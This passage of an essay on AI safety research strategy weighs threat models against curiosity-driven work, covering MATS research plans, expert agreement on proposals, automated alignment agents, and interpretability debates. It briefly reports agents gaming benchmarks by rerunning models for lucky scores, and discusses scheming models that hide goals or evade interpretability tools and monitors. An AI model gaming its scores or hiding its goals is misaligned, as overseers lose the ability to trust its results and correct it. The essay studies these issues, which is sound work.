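These are old self-reports without a comparison group, and scholars did much besides write plans. The plans were due halfway through the research phase, when scholars were already working with their mentors, so the exercise may have taught them to justify a project better than it taught them to choose one. The previous summer's programme had the same requirement, and the average score was 74. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that scholars tended to lose the most points on the threat model and the theory of impact, and that some mentors encouraged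 them to put their research ahead of the plan.

The clearest benefit was in raising money. At the start of the winter programme, 69% of scholars felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Rocket and colleagues credit much of this to the research plan, which they had modelled on a real grant application. Of the 42 scholars who then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, 30 got funding. Funding helps a new researcher, but funders can approve a plan that is wrong about AI.

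Newer data do not settle whether people who write better research plans go on to do better research. MATS later reported that 75% of the scholars in its spring 2024 extension published results in some form. Plan grades had helped decide who got into the extension, so this figure would need to be compared with the publication rate of the scholars MATS turned away. A 2025 survey reached 123 former scholars, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that it was voluntary and heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) is more promising because it combines reviews of research plans from five cohorts with the publications of former scholars. MATS collected these data to improve its admissions, but data of this kind could also help answer the question.

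### Can experts tell which project is better?

Writing out the reasons for a project helps more if other people can judge them. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how much experienced safety researchers agree about which research proposals are best. They had an AI system write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5.

At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, but this did not raise agreement overall. Researchers from different discussions agreed 49% of the time after revising their scores. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. The authors then kept only the pairs of proposals that such a researcher had scored at least two points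 apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that experts agree on which proposal is better about 77% of the time for the 92 remaining pairs.

The 77% therefore describes clear-cut cases. For an ordinary pair of proposals, one expert's preference poorly predicts another's. The choice of project may still matter, because experts may have disagreed only where proposals were about equally good. Many pairs could have been, since all the proposals came from the same AI system, which had already filtered out weaker ones. Nobody carried out the projects, so agreement between experts does not show that they were right.

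In the recorded discussions, about 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. A written threat model would at least make those expectations visible, but it would do little to help in the 17% of cases where somebody had misread the proposal.

### Once the problem is well specified

Also in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested what AI agents can do after somebody else has chosen the problem. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each failure came with a definition of the bad behaviour and three to five benchmarks to improve. The agents proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried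 again. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, though the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human ideas closed 20% on average. But Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

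In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so an expert's choice of where to start made no clear difference once a failure had good benchmarks.

If this holds more widely, AI agents will make it easy to search for solutions, and people will add more by deciding which failures to work on and how to measure them. But every run in the study began with a failure the authors had already picked, so the results are not evidence that some failures are more worth fixing than others, or that threat models help people find the right ones.

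They do show that the choice of proxy task matters. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so they were given several. The agents were also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running the same model in the hope of a lucky score. Arcadia Impact had similar trouble in three case studies of its own automated alignment research, where the scores its agents were trying to raise often did not reflect the purpose of the task.

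In the study by Chen and colleagues, "deception" means that a model states something it knows to be false when put under pressure. The model has about two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Fixing this behavior is worthwhile, but it should not much reassure someone who fears a capable AI with a hidden plan. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Before such agents could help with the AI in DeepMind's threat model, someone would have to turn that scenario into a task with a score, as Marks and colleagues tried to do with the auditing game.

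## Can important research be planned from a scenario?

A researcher arrives at the auditing game by reasoning backward from a scheming AI to a task that a team can finish this year. Ngo thinks people who reason this way will miss the most important research.

He said so in December 2025, in the comments on Google DeepMind's post about pragmatic interpretability. He was sceptical of arguments about theories of change, comparative advantage and work that produces results within ten years, because he expected them to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then trying to do it before they had invented the theory, and finally considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

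### Do great discoveries show that curiosity works?

Newton and Darwin are good evidence that a researcher can make a great discovery without a theory of impact. But we can't tell from them how often that happens, because Ngo picked them for having succeeded. Suppose a thousand people follow their curiosity and five of them transform their fields. Historians write about the five, and we can't learn from their books whether the same thousand people would have made two such discoveries or twenty by working backward from practical problems. Newton's curiosity also led him to study alchemy for decades, with little to show for it.

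In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) consoled discouraged colleagues with a list of fields that people once dismissed. For example, number theory later made modern encryption possible, and theoretical physics led to the atomic bomb. The list leaves out fields that people considered irrelevant and that remained so.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, answered Nanda's post with the story of Galileo. As Bau tells it in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), Venetian glassmakers were already grinding lenses for spectacles when Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass in 1609. He built his own, increased its magnification from threefold to twentyfold, and showed the Venetian Senate ships still hours away. The senators saw the military potential and doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical problem to solve,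 and found the moons of Jupiter.

A reader objected that Galileo had long worked on the deepest questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the text to say more about the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. With that correction, the story supports picking a deep question and looking for an instrument that could answer it. The story also depends on the spectacle-makers, whose practical trade produced the lenses.

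### What do Ngo and Shah disagree about?

Ngo went on to criticise much of AI safety for its "marginalist" mindset. His examples included capability evaluations, frightening demonstrations and SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. When Shah pushed back, Ngo said the word had been a mistake, because it mixed up two things he doubted. He then separated three kinds of work:

- **Persuasion** pays off mainly through politics, for example by giving politicians and company leaders evidence of danger.
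- **Engineering-type work** tries to make models more aligned using whatever methods seem to help.
- **Science-type work** also tries to make models more aligned, but it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it works, researchers will know in advance.

Ngo wanted more scientific research. He worried that pragmatic interpretability, though described as engineering, might in practice become a way to persuade people. For example, if researchers learn to stop models from acting differently when tested, developers could use this to find and fix misalignment, or it could mostly serve as evidence to show politicians.

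The worry has some basis, since DeepMind's North Star for catching a scheming model is to surface evidence. But in the 2022 threat model, society responds inadequately to early warnings. If that model is right, persuading people removes one of the steps toward catastrophe.

Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from engineering, so people who think engineering can prevent a catastrophe should generally lean toward it. He counted as engineering much academic research that most people would call science. His examples included monitoring a model's written reasoning and AI control (safeguards intended to hold even if the AI is working against its developers). He thought such work could decide whether a misalignment catastrophe happens, even if nobody could know in advance that it had solved the problem.

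Shah's point about progress doesn't determine which kind of work an additional researcher should do. If 95% of researchers do engineering-type work and produce 90% of the progress, the other 5% produce the remaining 10%, or about twice as much per person.

Ngo put the chance of doom below 50% and did not think that everyone will die unless somebody first understands intelligence. He claimed that you have to be trying to do something principled for your contribution to be robustly positive. Within AI safety, he thought only mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they reason) clearly met this standard. He did not know whether RLHF, evaluations and almost all governance work were good, bad or neutral overall. He thought engineering might still reduce the risk, but that this would require luck.

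Shah thought any part of the field, including the scientific part, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he still expected engineering-type work as a whole to reduce the risk substantially. He was unsure whether Ngo thought the expected benefit of that work was zero or objected to taking actions that might backfire.

Suppose a research programme has a 70% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, a 10% chance of raising it by five, and a 20% chance of not changing it. On average it lowers the risk by 0.7 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 3 points. Someone might reject the programme because they think help and harm are equally likely. They disagree with Shah about the facts, and evidence could change their mind. But if they accept these numbers and still reject the programme, they disagree with him about how to make decisions.

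Shah also found Ngo's combination of views odd. He argued that when a complicated situation could go either way, many different actions should each improve the odds, much as an extra hour of study matters most to a student near the pass mark. Someone who thinks the outcome is still open should therefore expect engineering to help. Shah allowed for exceptions, such as a world where people can barely tell which actions are improvements, but thought few people would hold such views. Eight months later, Ngo argued for a view close to the one in that example.

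### Can a scenario become an excuse?

Ngo's *What just happened?*, published in August 2026, is a history of how alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic helped to speed up AI. Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argued that the future could unfold in so many ways that researchers can easily find a scenario in which the work they already want to do is helpful. Outside incentives, or just a strong wish to have an impact, can then determine which scenario they believe.

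One of Ngo's cases is WebGPT, a language model that could look things up online. He remembers John Schulman, who was working on it at OpenAI in 2021, arguing that it could be seen as an alignment project, roughly because models with access to information would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

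Other researchers argued that rapid progress now would use up the easy gains and make later progress slower and safer. Ngo objected that people had used this argument to defend faster algorithmic progress, more investment and greater public understanding of AI, which left almost nothing that could slow progress later.

Ngo's account is useful evidence of what people said, but he judges their sincerity partly by how things turned out. He is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, and Christiano disputes one step in the story by arguing that RLHF was not very important for ChatGPT. Most of the arguments in the history are about timing and competition, not how a particular kind of AI would cause a catastrophe. A written threat model would have given critics something specific to criticise, but that helps only if colleagues are willing to do so, and Ngo's main complaint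 about the community is that its members were unwilling to criticise each other.

As a remedy, he proposes that researchers assume they are choosing on behalf of many people besides themselves. He thinks this would favour research that rewards deep investigation over work that mainly looks helpful on the margin. He also wants people to state the beliefs their decisions depend on and acknowledge when those beliefs prove false, which is close to what Shah recommends.

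### Did curiosity help to cause the problem?

Curiosity, like bad reasoning about impact, may have sped up AI. A commenter on the December post, apparently the computer engineer Wei Dai, agreed with Ngo that curiosity often drives important science, but suggested that it had also been the main driver of AI progress until commercial incentives took over in recent years. He hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity. One of his reasons was that researchers who are not strategic enough about "illegible" problems could do net harm. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, describes such problems as crucially important issues that almost nobody has noticed.

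Ngo replied that early AI researchers really were trying to understand thinking, and that with deep learning, the field paused this effort to pursue results that were easier to measure. He conceded that it is easy to make a theory fit the past.

Interpretability is a harder case for Ngo because it is one of the two fields he trusts. Potts lists several findings about the insides of networks that helped engineers build better ones. For example, the discovery of induction heads, small mechanisms that continue repeated patterns, led to better state space models, an alternative to the standard language model design. Potts counts this as a success, but someone worried about faster AI progress would have to count it as a drawback.

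### Research with no particular failure in mind

The ideal of fundamental progress that Ngo defends goes back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. Its *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) concludes a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent as separate from its surroundings, but a real AI runs on hardware that its actions can affect. The author did not usually try to "draw direct lines between research problems and specific AI failure modes", and was certainly not imagining a disaster caused by an AI that was "too Bayesian".

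MIRI's more general fear was that developers would be in a bad position if they built powerful systems using mistaken basic concepts of agency. MIRI thought ordinary AI progress probably wouldn't correct those concepts, since evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without any understanding of how they work.

This is a theory of impact without a specific risk model. In a research update from the same month, Soares described the attitude behind it as a sense that "becoming less confused is a sane way to approach AI alignment." According to Ngo's history, Soares had explained in 2015 that MIRI looked for confusions by asking what researchers still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. For instance, if nobody could say how to build a safe AI even with unlimited computing power, the obstacle cannot be a shortage of computers.

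MIRI also saw a danger in thinking only about practical impact. People who want firm conclusions are tempted to rely on whatever shaky premises are available, while curiosity draws their attention to what they don't understand. This warning is relevant to anyone who has just settled on a threat model.

It is hard to know whether the work is succeeding. A researcher who is slowly becoming less confused and one who is getting nowhere may feel much the same, and neither has a failure to test their ideas against. Ngo still considers fundamental progress of this kind plausible, but reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and various others no longer do.

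### The case for fully understanding neural networks

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defended the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, a fundamental goal that does come with measurements. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. Nanda had earlier told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of this project was probably dead.

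Gao accepted that less ambitious approaches can produce results sooner, but gave two reasons for wanting more ambitious ones. One is that some hypotheses, such as whether a model is scheming, are hard to distinguish from the outside. Gao compared this to fixing a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and piece together what is wrong, or open a debugger and see at once that several assumptions were false.

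The other reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models. Someone who fixes broken software by switching settings until it works can't predict when it will break again. Developers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to notice that it will fail on a new kind of model.

Gao's first reason is based on much the same scenario as DeepMind's, in which an AI hides its goals. A threat model can therefore lead to basic science as well as to a two-week experiment. Gao and Nanda disagree mainly about how closely the work needs to follow the scenario.

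They also disagree about what counts as progress. Gao agreed that a field needs good feedback, and argued that ambitious interpretability has it. Researchers can delete everything in a network outside the small circuit that supposedly explains a behaviour, then check whether the behaviour survives. In 2022, a well-known paper explained one simple behaviour with over two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models to be easier to understand, so the comparison is imperfect. On the strictest measures Gao knows of, every existing technique scores zero.

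Google DeepMind would still judge this work by what it lets people do, and its experience with sparse autoencoders is a reason for caution. Gao's tests are better than the reconstruction scores DeepMind relied on then, because they check whether an explanation is true. But a true explanation of a small model's behaviour may not help anyone catch a scheming model.

A commenter on Gao's post said AI systems cannot be fully understood, because they absorb much of the world's detail and no human can hold all of it. Answering one question at a time would not help, the commenter argued, because you would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network makes your answer wrong. The commenter still wanted most of these research programmes to continue. Another reader argued that simpler methods will eventually reach a limit, because models may learn to evade the tools, and that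 methods based on deeper understanding may be harder to fool.

The later critique *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) asked researchers to say honestly whether they are trying to understand a model or improve a score. Some new tools describe a model's internal activity in words. Such a tool might report that a model was thinking about being evaluated when nothing in the activity encodes that thought. The tool could still be useful, but it would mislead a developer who took its report as an explanation.

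### Exploring with a deadline

Google DeepMind conceded that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration and that aggressive time limits might sacrifice some of them. Its team disagrees about how much of this exploration to do, but agrees that some of the field should ideally do it. The team's argument is about what the next researcher should work on. It believes that the field already has too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it, though it admits that this is hard to measure.

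The team therefore has separate rules for exploratory projects. It advises researchers to begin in a *robustly useful setting*, one that resembles future AI systems in important ways and is likely to produce something interesting. Reasoning models and real cases of deception by deployed models both qualify. Very small language models don't, because their quirks may not carry over to future systems.

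Researchers then follow their curiosity for a fixed time. DeepMind's team aims for a signal within two weeks but allows longer for slow work such as designing new architectures. Every few days, researchers should stop and ask what the main idea is. If the time runs out and they want to continue without a proxy task, they should set a new limit and extend only once.

At the end, researchers look for a proxy task that tests what they think they have found, and they may choose the task to fit the finding. The task can be as simple as predicting what a change to the model will do. If they can't find a suitable task after a real effort, they should stop.

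In one project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. Given the "Wait", the base model could continue quite well by itself. The researchers guessed that training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model to determine when it should backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers would not have known from a threat model to look at the word "Wait", but they needed the final test to know that it mattered.

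Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic works with fewer limits. As in the Sonnet 4.5 work, the team takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever comes to mind until it understands it. One project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they noticed that the main direction in which the model's internal activity varied seemed to track how much it was acting as the Assistant. Their task was then to keep activity high in that direction and see whether the model became harder to manipulate without losing ability.

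DeepMind's team admits that this project might have failed if the researchers had started with proxy tasks, and that a strict two-week limit could have ended it too. The team thinks Lindsey's group can relax the rules because it has excellent judgment about what to pursue and is often among the first to look inside a new frontier model, where there is plenty left to find. The team doesn't expect most of its readers to be in that position. It doesn't report how many of the group's other explorations failed.

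Organisations can also spread the risk, so that individual researchers don't have to. *Sequent* (June 2026) announces a nonprofit that will pursue several theoretical and empirical bets together, because its founders expect progress in one area to help the others. Its leaders include Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop RLHF and later worked on the theory of debate.
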